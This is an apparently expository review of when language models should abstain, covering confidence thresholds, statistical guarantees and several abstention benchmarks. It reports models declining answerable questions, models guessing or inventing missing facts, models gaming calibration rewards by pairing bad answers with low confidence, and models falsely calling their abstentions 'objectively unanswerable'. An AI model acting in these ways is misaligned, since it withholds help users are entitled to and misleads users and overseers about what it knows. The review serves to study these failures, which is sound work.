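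Suppose a veterinary chatbot receives 1,000 questions. It has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly on each of 600 easy questions, a 0.6 chance on each of 250 middling ones, and a 0.2 chance on each of 150 hard ones. Assume for now that it is perfectly calibrated, so its confidence in each answer equals its chance of being right. If it answers everything, it should get 570 easy questions, 150 middling ones and 30 hard ones right. That makes 750 right and 250 wrong, so with c = 3 it scores 750 − 750 = 0. Under Chow's rule it answers only the easy questions, because 0.6 and 0.2 are both below the 0.75 threshold. It should then get 570 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 570 − 90 = 480.

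Kalai and colleagues point out that rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If the chatbot gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining, it again does best to answer only when it is more than 75% confident. It would score 750 by answering everything and 570 + 300 = 870 by declining 400 questions, so declining them is still the better policy, though the totals differ from those under the penalty.

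### Trading coverage for errors

The chatbot has three sensible policies, which differ in coverage and selective risk.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 100% | 25% | 750 | 500 | 0 |
| Decline the hard questions | 720 | 130 | 85% | 15.3% | 720 | 590 | 330 |
| Decline the hard and middling questions | 570 | 30 | 60% | 5% | 570 | 540 | 480 |

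A different policy scores best at each penalty. Declining the hard questions gives up only 30 right answers and avoids 120 wrong ones. Declining the middling questions as well gives up another 150 right answers and avoids only 100 wrong ones, or 1.5 right answers for every error avoided, so it is worth doing only if the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 points. Chow's rule gives the same result, because at a penalty of 1.5 its threshold for answering is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, which is the chatbot's chance of being right on a middling question.

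A limit on selective risk is a different requirement from a confidence threshold. Suppose a regulator allowed the chatbot an error rate of 10% among its answers. It could answer all 600 easy questions and 100 of the middling ones, with 70 errors in 700 answers. Each of the 100 middling answers would have a 40% chance of being wrong, but the easy questions would keep the average down. A 75% confidence threshold would rule out all 100 of those middling answers.

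A system can achieve an error rate of zero if its coverage can be very low. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates, but it is useless for most purposes. OpenAI could therefore claim both that accuracy will never reach 100% and that hallucinations are not inevitable.

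Real systems gain less reliability from abstaining than the imaginary chatbot does, because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less cleanly. Şenol (*When Should LLMs Abstain?*, 2026) tested eleven language models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each model first listed the information it would need to answer a question, then rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the models answered 87.6% of the questions on average. Their selective risk, the error rate on the questions they answered, was 10.3%, compared with 13.1% when they reasoned step by step and had to answer every question.

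All eleven models improved, but the method also removed a fairly large number of right answers. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell by about 4 and right answers by about 8, so the method raises the total score only if an error loses more than roughly 2 points for each point a right answer earns. About 69% of the abstentions fell on questions the same model got right when it had to answer, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the models were choosing from a list. Random abstentions would have done worse, with only about 13% of them falling on errors instead of 31%.

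### Who answers the declined questions

A pet owner still has to do something after the chatbot declines a question, and a score of 0 for abstaining leaves that out. If the chatbot declines 400 questions, how many of them must the owners get right for the total number of right answers to rise?

If the chatbot had answered those 400 questions, it would have got 150 middling ones and 30 hard ones right, a total of 180, or 45%. If people answer them instead and are right with probability h, the total number of right answers across all questions becomes 570 + 400h. This exceeds the 750 from having the chatbot answer everything only if h is greater than 0.45. The size of the penalty doesn't matter here, because someone answers every question under both policies, so each extra right answer means one fewer wrong answer.

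Chow's threshold can therefore be the wrong one when people will act regardless. Suppose owners are right half the time on both middling and hard questions. If the chatbot answers only the easy questions, the total is 570 + 200 = 770. If it also answers the middling ones, on which it is right 60% of the time, the total is 720 + 75 = 795. The total is highest when the chatbot answers every question on which it is more likely to be right than the owner, but a 75% threshold makes it leave the middling questions to owners, who will do worse. This calculation assumes that owners follow the answers they get and that their own judgment gets neither better nor worse. Only experiments can check those assumptions.

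The rule can also account for the harm abstaining does. If the user loses d points when the system abstains, for instance because a sick animal goes untreated overnight, the system should answer whenever p is above (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and d = 1, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%, and the chatbot should answer the middling questions. If abstaining instead sends the owner to a vet whose help is worth 0.8 points on average (d = −0.8), the threshold rises to 95%, and even the easy questions are barely worth answering. The argument in section 2 about the man with epilepsy depends on the size of d.

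### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers rarely use a penalty of 3 when they train or choose models. Most benchmarks set c to 0, and the table shows that answering everything then scores 750, while the policy with a fifth of the selective risk scores 570. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, even for a model that is almost certain to be wrong. Whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, at least one response has some chance of being correct, so its expected score is above zero, while an abstention scores exactly zero.

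Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, and even there an abstention might score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination. Several of the others also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a confident wrong answer, which further increases the expected score from guessing.

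In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues show how this can discourage a developer from adopting a useful fix. They gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the fix, each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if they didn't, it abstained. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. Losing 7 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 30 wrong ones raises the score if each wrong answer is penalized by more than about a quarter of a point. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, though, all four models' scores would have dropped.

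As a remedy, they suggest stating the penalty in an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then says that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This formula is Chow's rule solved for c. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Some exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the marking scheme before they start.

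Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in machine learning too. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. If it is hidden, a developer has to pick one level of caution, and none of the three policies in the table scores best at every penalty. A model that is told the penalty can answer everything at c = 0, decline the hard questions at c = 1 and also decline the middling ones at c = 3, and so score best each time. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing error rates at different stated thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage. Whether current models behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

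They also want these instructions in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, and not only in special tests for hallucination. Adding one test that rewards caution will not change much if a dozen better-known tests penalize it. When they added a stated penalty of 1 to the SimpleQA questions, the double-checking fix raised all four models' scores, so a developer using that leaderboard would have reason to adopt it.

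The proposal has a weakness that its proponents concede. People almost never tell a chatbot how confident it must be, so a test with no stated threshold is closer to ordinary use. A model might learn to abstain when it is told the penalty for an error and keep guessing when it isn't. A deployer could partly fix this by putting a threshold in the system prompt, but would then have to decide how serious an error is, a judgement that the stated penalty was meant to spare the benchmark designer. Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstained also leaves no suitable category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 20 mg".

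Later papers use this idea to train models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that training models to follow stated confidence targets is feasible across benchmarks and model sizes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied training that rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. Poorly designed rewards made models less accurate than training for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions. A likely reason is that a model can earn the calibration reward by giving a bad answer and stating low confidence in it, which is much easier than solving a hard problem.

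Long answers are also difficult because Chow's rule assumes one question with one answer. If a reply about a dog's diet makes ten separate claims, each with an independent 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, so the reply falls below the 75% threshold even though every claim passes it. Abstaining on individual claims is a possible solution, but *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why it is difficult. Replacing one claim with "I don't know" often makes the reply incoherent, as when a later step in a calculation depends on the missing one. It is also unclear what counts as a correct intermediate step, and nobody has labelled the steps as right or wrong for the model to learn from.

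### When the confidence figures are wrong

The chatbot has been perfectly calibrated so far. Suppose instead that it is overconfident and reports 80% confidence on the middling questions, where it is right 60% of the time. With c = 3, it now answers 850 questions and scores 330 instead of 480. If it were underconfident and reported 70% on the easy questions, it would decline all 1,000 and score 0, the same as if it had answered them all.

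Both faults are fairly easy to repair, because in each case the chatbot still reports more confidence on questions it is more likely to get right. Someone with a few hundred marked answers can check how often the chatbot is right when it reports 80% confidence, and move the threshold accordingly. No threshold helps if the chatbot's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, because it is then abstaining at random.

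Some models may be in that position, at least on some tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to work out which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of the six, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a reader could infer more from a figure of 90% about which model had produced it than about whether the answer was right. The task is narrow and odd, and a model that fails at it could still give useful confidence figures for drug doses or birthdays. But a developer can't assume that the figures will be informative on a new kind of question.

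Later training seems to be part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its first stage of training, and they note that reinforcement learning can make models less well calibrated. This is consistent with their theorem that a well-calibrated first-stage model must produce errors, because calibration in the theorem concerns how often the model produces each piece of text. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and picks each date with probability 1/365 is well calibrated in this sense, but nearly always wrong. If it used the same 1/365 as its confidence in the answer, it would abstain under Chow's rule at any reasonable penalty for errors.

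A confidence figure can also be too coarse to act on. In Şenol's test, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' ratings bunched together. Nearly all the effect came between 0.80 and 0.90. Şenol treats the threshold as a setting to tune by trial and does not claim that a 0.90 rating means a 90% chance of being right.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

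If a model's confidence figures are unreliable, a developer can measure how reliable its answers are at each abstention threshold and allow for chance variation in the results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a method of this kind. It works with any uncertainty score, even one that isn't a probability, such as how much a model's repeated answers disagree.

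1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, α, and the highest acceptable chance, δ, that the method will fail. List K candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the model on test questions that resemble the ones users will ask. Record the uncertainty score of each answer and whether the answer is right.
3. For each candidate threshold, work out the error rate among the answers that the system would have given, and add a safety margin that depends on how many there are.
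4. Use the threshold that lets the system answer most often while its error rate plus margin stays at or below α. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

The simplest safety margin for n answers is √(ln(K/δ) / 2n), where K is the number of policies considered and δ is the accepted chance of failure. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. Suppose the veterinary chatbot's developer wants at most 10% errors, accepts a 5% chance of failure, and considers the three policies in the table. Suppose also that her 1,000 test questions come out exactly as expected. For the easy questions alone, the error rate is 5% and the margin is √(ln 60 / 1,200), or about 5.8 percentage points. The total is 10.8%, just over her limit, so she gets no threshold, even though the true error rate is half of what she would allow.

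Dong and Shinnou also offer a more exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which directly uses the probability of each possible number of errors. The bound is a little over 7% for the easy questions, so the chatbot may answer them. It is about 18% for the easy and middling questions together, so the chatbot has to decline the middling ones.

The formula includes K because the more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely it is that a bad one will look good by chance. Dividing the 5% among the three candidates keeps the total chance of being misled at 5% or less. This guarantees a probability of at least 95% that the developer will either choose a threshold whose true selective risk is at most 10% or choose none.

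The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The test questions and the users' questions must be exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same source in the same mix. The model and its settings must stay the same after the test. A company that rents its model from another firm may not be able to ensure this, because, as Şenol notes, the model behind a hosted service can change without the customer finding out. The developer must also fix the candidate thresholds in advance. The algorithm that Dong and Shinnou print instead tries every score in the test data as a threshold and gives each the full δ, so their proof does not cover it. A developer should follow the version in their text. The guarantee also covers only what the developer counted as an error. If she marked "about 50 mg" as right when the answer was 60 mg, the guarantee does not limit mistakes like that.

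Dong and Shinnou report that, in tests on seven language models, the method kept errors within the chosen limits while still letting the models answer a good share of the questions. This improves on choosing a threshold by eye. It provides a stated error rate and a stated chance of being wrong about that rate, which is close to what an auditor would want when the reason for requiring abstention is reliability.

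### Averages, groups and changing questions

A guarantee about selective risk covers only the average error rate across the questions answered. If the developer relaxed her limit to 20%, the exact calculation would allow the chatbot to answer both the easy and the middling questions. Its overall error rate would be 15.3%, but an owner with a middling question would get a wrong answer 40% of the time, and nothing on her screen would show which kind of question she had asked.

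Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 questions come from dog owners and 150 from rabbit owners, and that the chatbot answers only when it is 95% confident. It answers 600 questions and gets 570 right, so its confidence is accurate overall. But some questions about rabbits look just like common questions about dogs, and the chatbot confidently gives the answer for dogs. Other questions about rabbits look unfamiliar, and it declines them although it would have got most of them right. The numbers could come out like this.

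| Owners | Questions | Wrong if it answers all | Questions answered | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 850 | 225 (26.5%) | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| Rabbits | 150 | 25 (16.7%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |

Abstaining reduced the chatbot's overall error rate from 25% to 5% but made its answers to rabbit owners less reliable. When it answered everything, it was more accurate for them than for dog owners, but once it began to abstain, it was ten times as error-prone for them. An auditor who saw only the overall rates in the bottom row would miss this and approve the system. The example is invented, but the same thing can happen whenever a confidence signal works well for most users and badly for a minority.

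The remedy is to measure selective risk for each group separately, which takes more data. With only 100 answers to rabbit owners, the simple margin grows from 5.8 percentage points to about 14, so even a system that made no errors would miss a 10% target under that formula. The developer also has to think of the right groups beforehand, and she may well check by species and language but not by whether the owner writes in full sentences.

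A change in what people ask can also undo the guarantee. Take the chatbot that may answer both easy and middling questions under the 20% limit. Suppose its good reputation leads people to ask it harder questions, and the mix becomes 300 easy, 550 middling and 150 hard. It still answers 850 questions, so its coverage is unchanged, but it now gets 235 of them wrong, an error rate of 27.6%. An operator who monitored only the abstention rate would not notice the problem. After the same change, a calibrated chatbot with a 75% confidence threshold would answer only the 300 easy questions, still with a 5% error rate, and the sharp fall in coverage would alert the operator.

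Even that protection fails if a given level of confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy on the new questions. This can happen when a medicine comes on the market after the model's training and the model treats it like an older one with a similar name. Şenol's results suggest how large such a gap might be. At the same threshold of 0.90, selective risk was 10.3% on TruthfulQA and 33.0% on 300 questions from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual queries, which five of the models answered in their own words. Şenol warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the format and marking differed, and leaves open whether a threshold chosen on one kind of question will work on another. Until someone has settled that for a particular system, its operator needs newly marked answers whenever the questions change.

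## Benchmark tests of whether models abstain when they should

The veterinary chatbot in the worked example could tell its easy questions from its hard ones. A test of whether real models can do the same needs questions they should answer as well as questions they should decline, because a model that declined everything would get full marks on a test with only the second kind.

### AbstentionBench

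The usual starting point is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. They reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more by taking problems from well-known mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about a boy who buys and eats apples, for example, might become "How many apples does he have left?" Together the 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison.

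The questions fall into six scenarios. A question may have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Its answer may have changed since the model was trained. It may also leave out background needed to answer it, such as the dog's weight, or details needed to tell what the user meant.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. It was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The sample included no replies from reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, although the benchmark's best-known result is about these models.

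Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly reported recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical question set. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Within the Llama family, size made almost no difference, even though the largest model tested had about fifty times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest.

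The best-known result came from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. When a problem lacked necessary facts, the reasoning models often made them up and then solved it. Some expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. When the researchers let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of altered problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

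A system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model without significantly reducing precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. But precision can stay high even when a model abstains too often. If a test had four unanswerable questions for every answerable one, a model that declined everything would still have a precision of 80%.

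Developers have since replaced the models in this study, which include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The results are a reason to test current models in the same way, but we can't infer from them how those models behave.

### Reasoning and abstention in newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared people with reasoning models from six families. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. They answered questions from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, a set of school mathematics problems that are each missing one necessary number. The prompt warned them that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

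Every reasoning model abstained less accurately than it answered, and less accurately than the people did. The versions of the same models without reasoning training did not have this weakness, and overall they abstained more accurately than they answered. The reasoning models also tended to write at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, even though they noticed that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

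The comparison with humans is less reliable. Participants answered only 24 questions. They saw examples of both kinds and then chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which is easier than noticing unprompted that a question has no definite answer. The researchers also dropped 43 of the 126 participants for failing an attention check, and those who remained were probably more careful than average. Even so, people were better at recognising answerable mathematics problems than unanswerable ones, so they share some of the models' weakness.

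Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models, rewarding them for stopping once they had worked out whether a question was missing information. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the models kept their ability to answer, so the gain did not come from declining more questions of every kind. But the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the models might do less well with unfamiliar kinds of missing information.

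A robot that fails to abstain may move something it shouldn't. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs of rooms and workbenches together with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. One was "Give me the rubber duck" when no duck was in view, and another was to move "the wooden block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%.

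Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the large and small models abstained about equally often, and they abstained less as the researchers raised the reasoning level from none to high. AbstentionBench found the same pattern with older models and a different kind of task.

Prompting had a much larger effect. On 1,000 of the instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3% when the system prompt set out when to abstain. Such a large increase suggests that the model could often detect the problem but did not treat declining as an option. The prompt could also have made the model decline nearly everything. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it includes only instructions that a robot should decline, so a model that always abstained would score 100%.

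Some of the labels are also debatable. Yeke and colleagues count it as a failure when a model plans to search for an object it can't see and then fetch it, though many people would want a household robot to do that. When there are several identical blocks on a table, picking up any of them may be fine. Models abstained on only 2.6% of the instructions with an ambiguous target, but a cautious human helper might not have asked about some of these instructions either.

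*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) does include questions that models should answer. It has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the computer game Minecraft, written using a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. The unanswerable questions concern things added to the wiki later, such as copper horse armour, which gives 4 armour points. When asked for this number, Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no documents to consult, answered 8. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed, so it would give none.

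Thakur and colleagues do not count a claim that the item doesn't exist as an abstention, because the model had no way of knowing that. They could switch reasoning on and off in 13 of the 27 models without changing anything else, which allows a cleaner comparison than one between two separately trained models. Without access to the wiki, reasoning significantly lowered abstention in eight of these 13, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed, and the findings about reasoning changed when Thakur and colleagues counted such denials as abstentions. With access to the wiki, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

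Newer models were no better at abstaining than older ones, and larger models were no better than smaller ones, although the larger ones gave more correct answers. Access to the wiki helped far more. With five passages per question, models abstained on an average of 56.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17.1% without passages, and their accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. In 33 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, access to the wiki raised both the abstention rate on unanswerable questions and the share of answerable questions that the model attempted. In these cases, the models became better at telling the two kinds of question apart rather than more cautious overall.

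When models could ask for up to two more rounds of passages, accuracy rose by less than one point, but abstention on the unanswerable questions fell to 46.4%, undoing part of the gain. In one case, a model that had correctly declined a question about an unfamiliar creature searched again, found a passage about a similar creature, and used it to answer.

These studies largely agree that reasoning can make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain, though the size of the effect depends on the task and on how the researchers define abstaining. None compared reasoning levels in the leading models of late 2026.

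### Abstaining more often or on the right questions

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including some of those leading models, on 194 multiple-choice questions they wrote from published research on the Arctic. Each question has two versions. One offers the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so that only abstaining is correct. Each model answered both versions three times with high reasoning effort.

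The table gives results per hundred questions for four of them. The "right" and "wrong" columns are approximate, calculated from the rates that Wilcox and colleagues report.

| Model | Right, with the right answer offered | Wrong, with the right answer offered | Abstained, with the right answer offered | Abstained, with the right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 74 |
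| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra abstained on 74% of the questions that had no correct option, but it also abstained on 63% of those that had one, so recall alone overstates its ability to tell when to abstain. About 54% of its abstentions were on questions without a correct option, compared with 50% for a model that always abstains. Across all eight models, removing the correct option raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points. After correction for the number of models tested, the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

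Astra's caution still bought a good deal of reliability. When a right answer was on offer and Astra chose an option, it was wrong only about 8% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra gave about 23 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Sol and about 39 fewer wrong ones. By the arithmetic of the previous section, that is a good trade whenever an error costs more than about 0.6 of what a right answer is worth. (These are different models, so abstention may not account for the whole difference.)

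Astra was this reliable only when the right answer was among the options. When that answer was removed, Astra picked a wrong option on 26 of every 100 questions, up from 3. In many cases, it had apparently been choosing the most plausible option without knowing the finding well enough to notice when it was missing. Users who ask questions in their own words don't give the model a list that includes the answer, so the 8% error rate may be a poor guide to how well it would do for them.

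The 63 abstentions also do not measure over-abstention exactly, because Wilcox and colleagues did not make the models answer the questions they had declined. Şenol did so on an easier test and found that about 69% of the abstentions were over-abstention. For Astra on the Arctic questions, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 63. A few of the abstentions may also have been justified, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

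Training a model specifically to abstain can make it abstain on many answerable questions too. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained this way. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three had become more cautious, but they were no better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions than the best of the ordinary models.

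### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes a benchmark of difficult factual questions. These questions have answers, unlike those in the tests so far, which nobody could answer from the information given to the model, and the model must judge whether it knows them. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer without web search or other tools, and are instructed to answer only if confident and reminded that abstaining is better than being wrong.

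A second language model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it would need to check a reliable source, the reply is marked as not attempted.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, partly correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, it is

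100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The benchmark's scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Scoring abstention this way was a problem in 2025, when only three of 36 models scored above zero and a model that never answered would have ranked fourth. Because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, the confidence threshold for answering under Chow's rule is 50%.

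Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate,

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not fully correct. Readers can easily mistake it for selective risk, which is the share of incorrect answers among the questions a model chose to answer, and the two can differ widely. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a figure by declining almost every question. If it answered two questions in a hundred and got one of them wrong, its hallucination rate would be about 1%, but half of its answers would be false.

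In October 2026 the company replaced this test with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Any two of net score, accuracy and hallucination rate give the third, and together they give the selective risk. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is H(1 − A). Leaving partly correct answers aside, the share of attempted answers that are wrong is

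H(1 − A) / (A + H(1 − A)).

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22% incorrectly and its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
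| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions per hundred right than Carbon, but about one in four of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. Carbon's answers therefore deserve more trust from a reader who can't check them. Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. It would surely have got some of those right if required to answer, but the published figures do not include how many.

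If errors cost nothing, Fable 5.1 wins, but if each error costs 3 points, it scores about 2 and Carbon about 45. (The models did not know of any such penalty, and with a clear statement of it they might have behaved differently.)

A model with a very low hallucination rate can also have a lower net score. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but was not in the top three on net score. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left roughly half or more without a full answer.

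Scores have risen steeply since 2025, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score of 4.8. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original version with 44. Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Opus 4.1 was right on 36% of questions and wrong on about 31%. On the same version, Fable 5.1 was right on 67% and wrong on about 24%, which lowered selective risk from 46% to 26%. But Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about 73% of the questions it did not get right, compared with about 49% for Opus 4.1. This does not prove that Claude models have become more inclined to guess, because the questions a more knowledgeable model fails to get right are harder and perhaps more likely to prompt a guess, but the fall in the error rate is no evidence that they have become better at abstaining.

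Companies have some reason to care about these scores because AA-Omniscience v1.1 counts toward Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for when they argued that well-known benchmarks should stop rewarding guesses, though AA-Omniscience is only one of the nine tests in the ranking.

### Test questions and real questions

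All of these tests grade replies without showing them to anyone who needs the answer. AbstentionBench gives the same credit for a hedge, a clarifying question and a bare "I don't know", although these would affect the man with epilepsy very differently. The tests are therefore relevant to the reliability reason for requiring abstention but not to the trust reason.

The questions also differ from those that people usually ask. Some of AbstentionBench's questions come from real web searches, but many are ordinary problems with information removed. Yeke and colleagues wrote their instructions by filling in templates. AA-Omniscience bars models from searching the web, which many chatbots now do, and the Minecraft results suggest that access to documents can change how often a model abstains more than its size or age does. Prior exposure to the questions seems a smaller worry, at least for AA-Omniscience.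 Across 86 models, scores on its published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Several tests also tell the model that it may abstain, either in the instructions or by listing abstention as an answer option. Few users do this. The robot test showed that the wording of a prompt can matter a lot, so a model's score under a cautious instruction may poorly predict what it does when someone just types a question.

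The proportion of unanswerable questions also matters. It is nearly a third in the Minecraft test and half in the Arctic test. Suppose only one in ten questions put to a real service were unanswerable, and Trust-Align 3B abstained at the same rates as in the Minecraft test. Of 1,000 questions, it would rightly decline 89 and would also decline about 508 that the service's documents could answer. None of these benchmarks estimates the real proportion, which is likely to be quite different for a vet's website and a programming assistant.

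## Experiments on whether a declined answer reflects real uncertainty

A benchmark measures how often a model abstains, but not why. GPT-6 Astra declined 63% of the Arctic questions that included a right answer. It may have been unsure of most of them, or it may have learned that declining is a good choice whenever it is offered. Users can treat an abstention as a sign of doubt only if doubt caused it, which is why real uncertainty came first among the conditions for a trustworthy abstention. To find the cause, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the prompt's wording or the model's internal activity, and check whether the abstentions change too.

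### Abstention Inflation

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They then asked again, changing only the permitted answers by adding "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

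With the extra option, the models' average accuracy fell from 79% to 60%, and they chose "Unknown" for about 35% of the problems. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 62% to 23% on one of the two sets of problems. Ling and colleagues call this effect Abstention Inflation.

They then replaced "Unknown" with words unrelated to the problems. The models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown"; the rates differed by at most 6.2 percentage points. So the presence of a third option matters much more than its name. But the models may still have been uncertain. One wrote that it could not determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

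The researchers then removed the extra option from the problems that the models had declined. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% by chance. Solving a third of the problems and guessing on the rest would give about the same score. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models chose "objectively unanswerable" over their own inability at least 94.6% of the time. Every problem had an answer, so this explanation was always false, and a user who believed it would stop looking for the answer.

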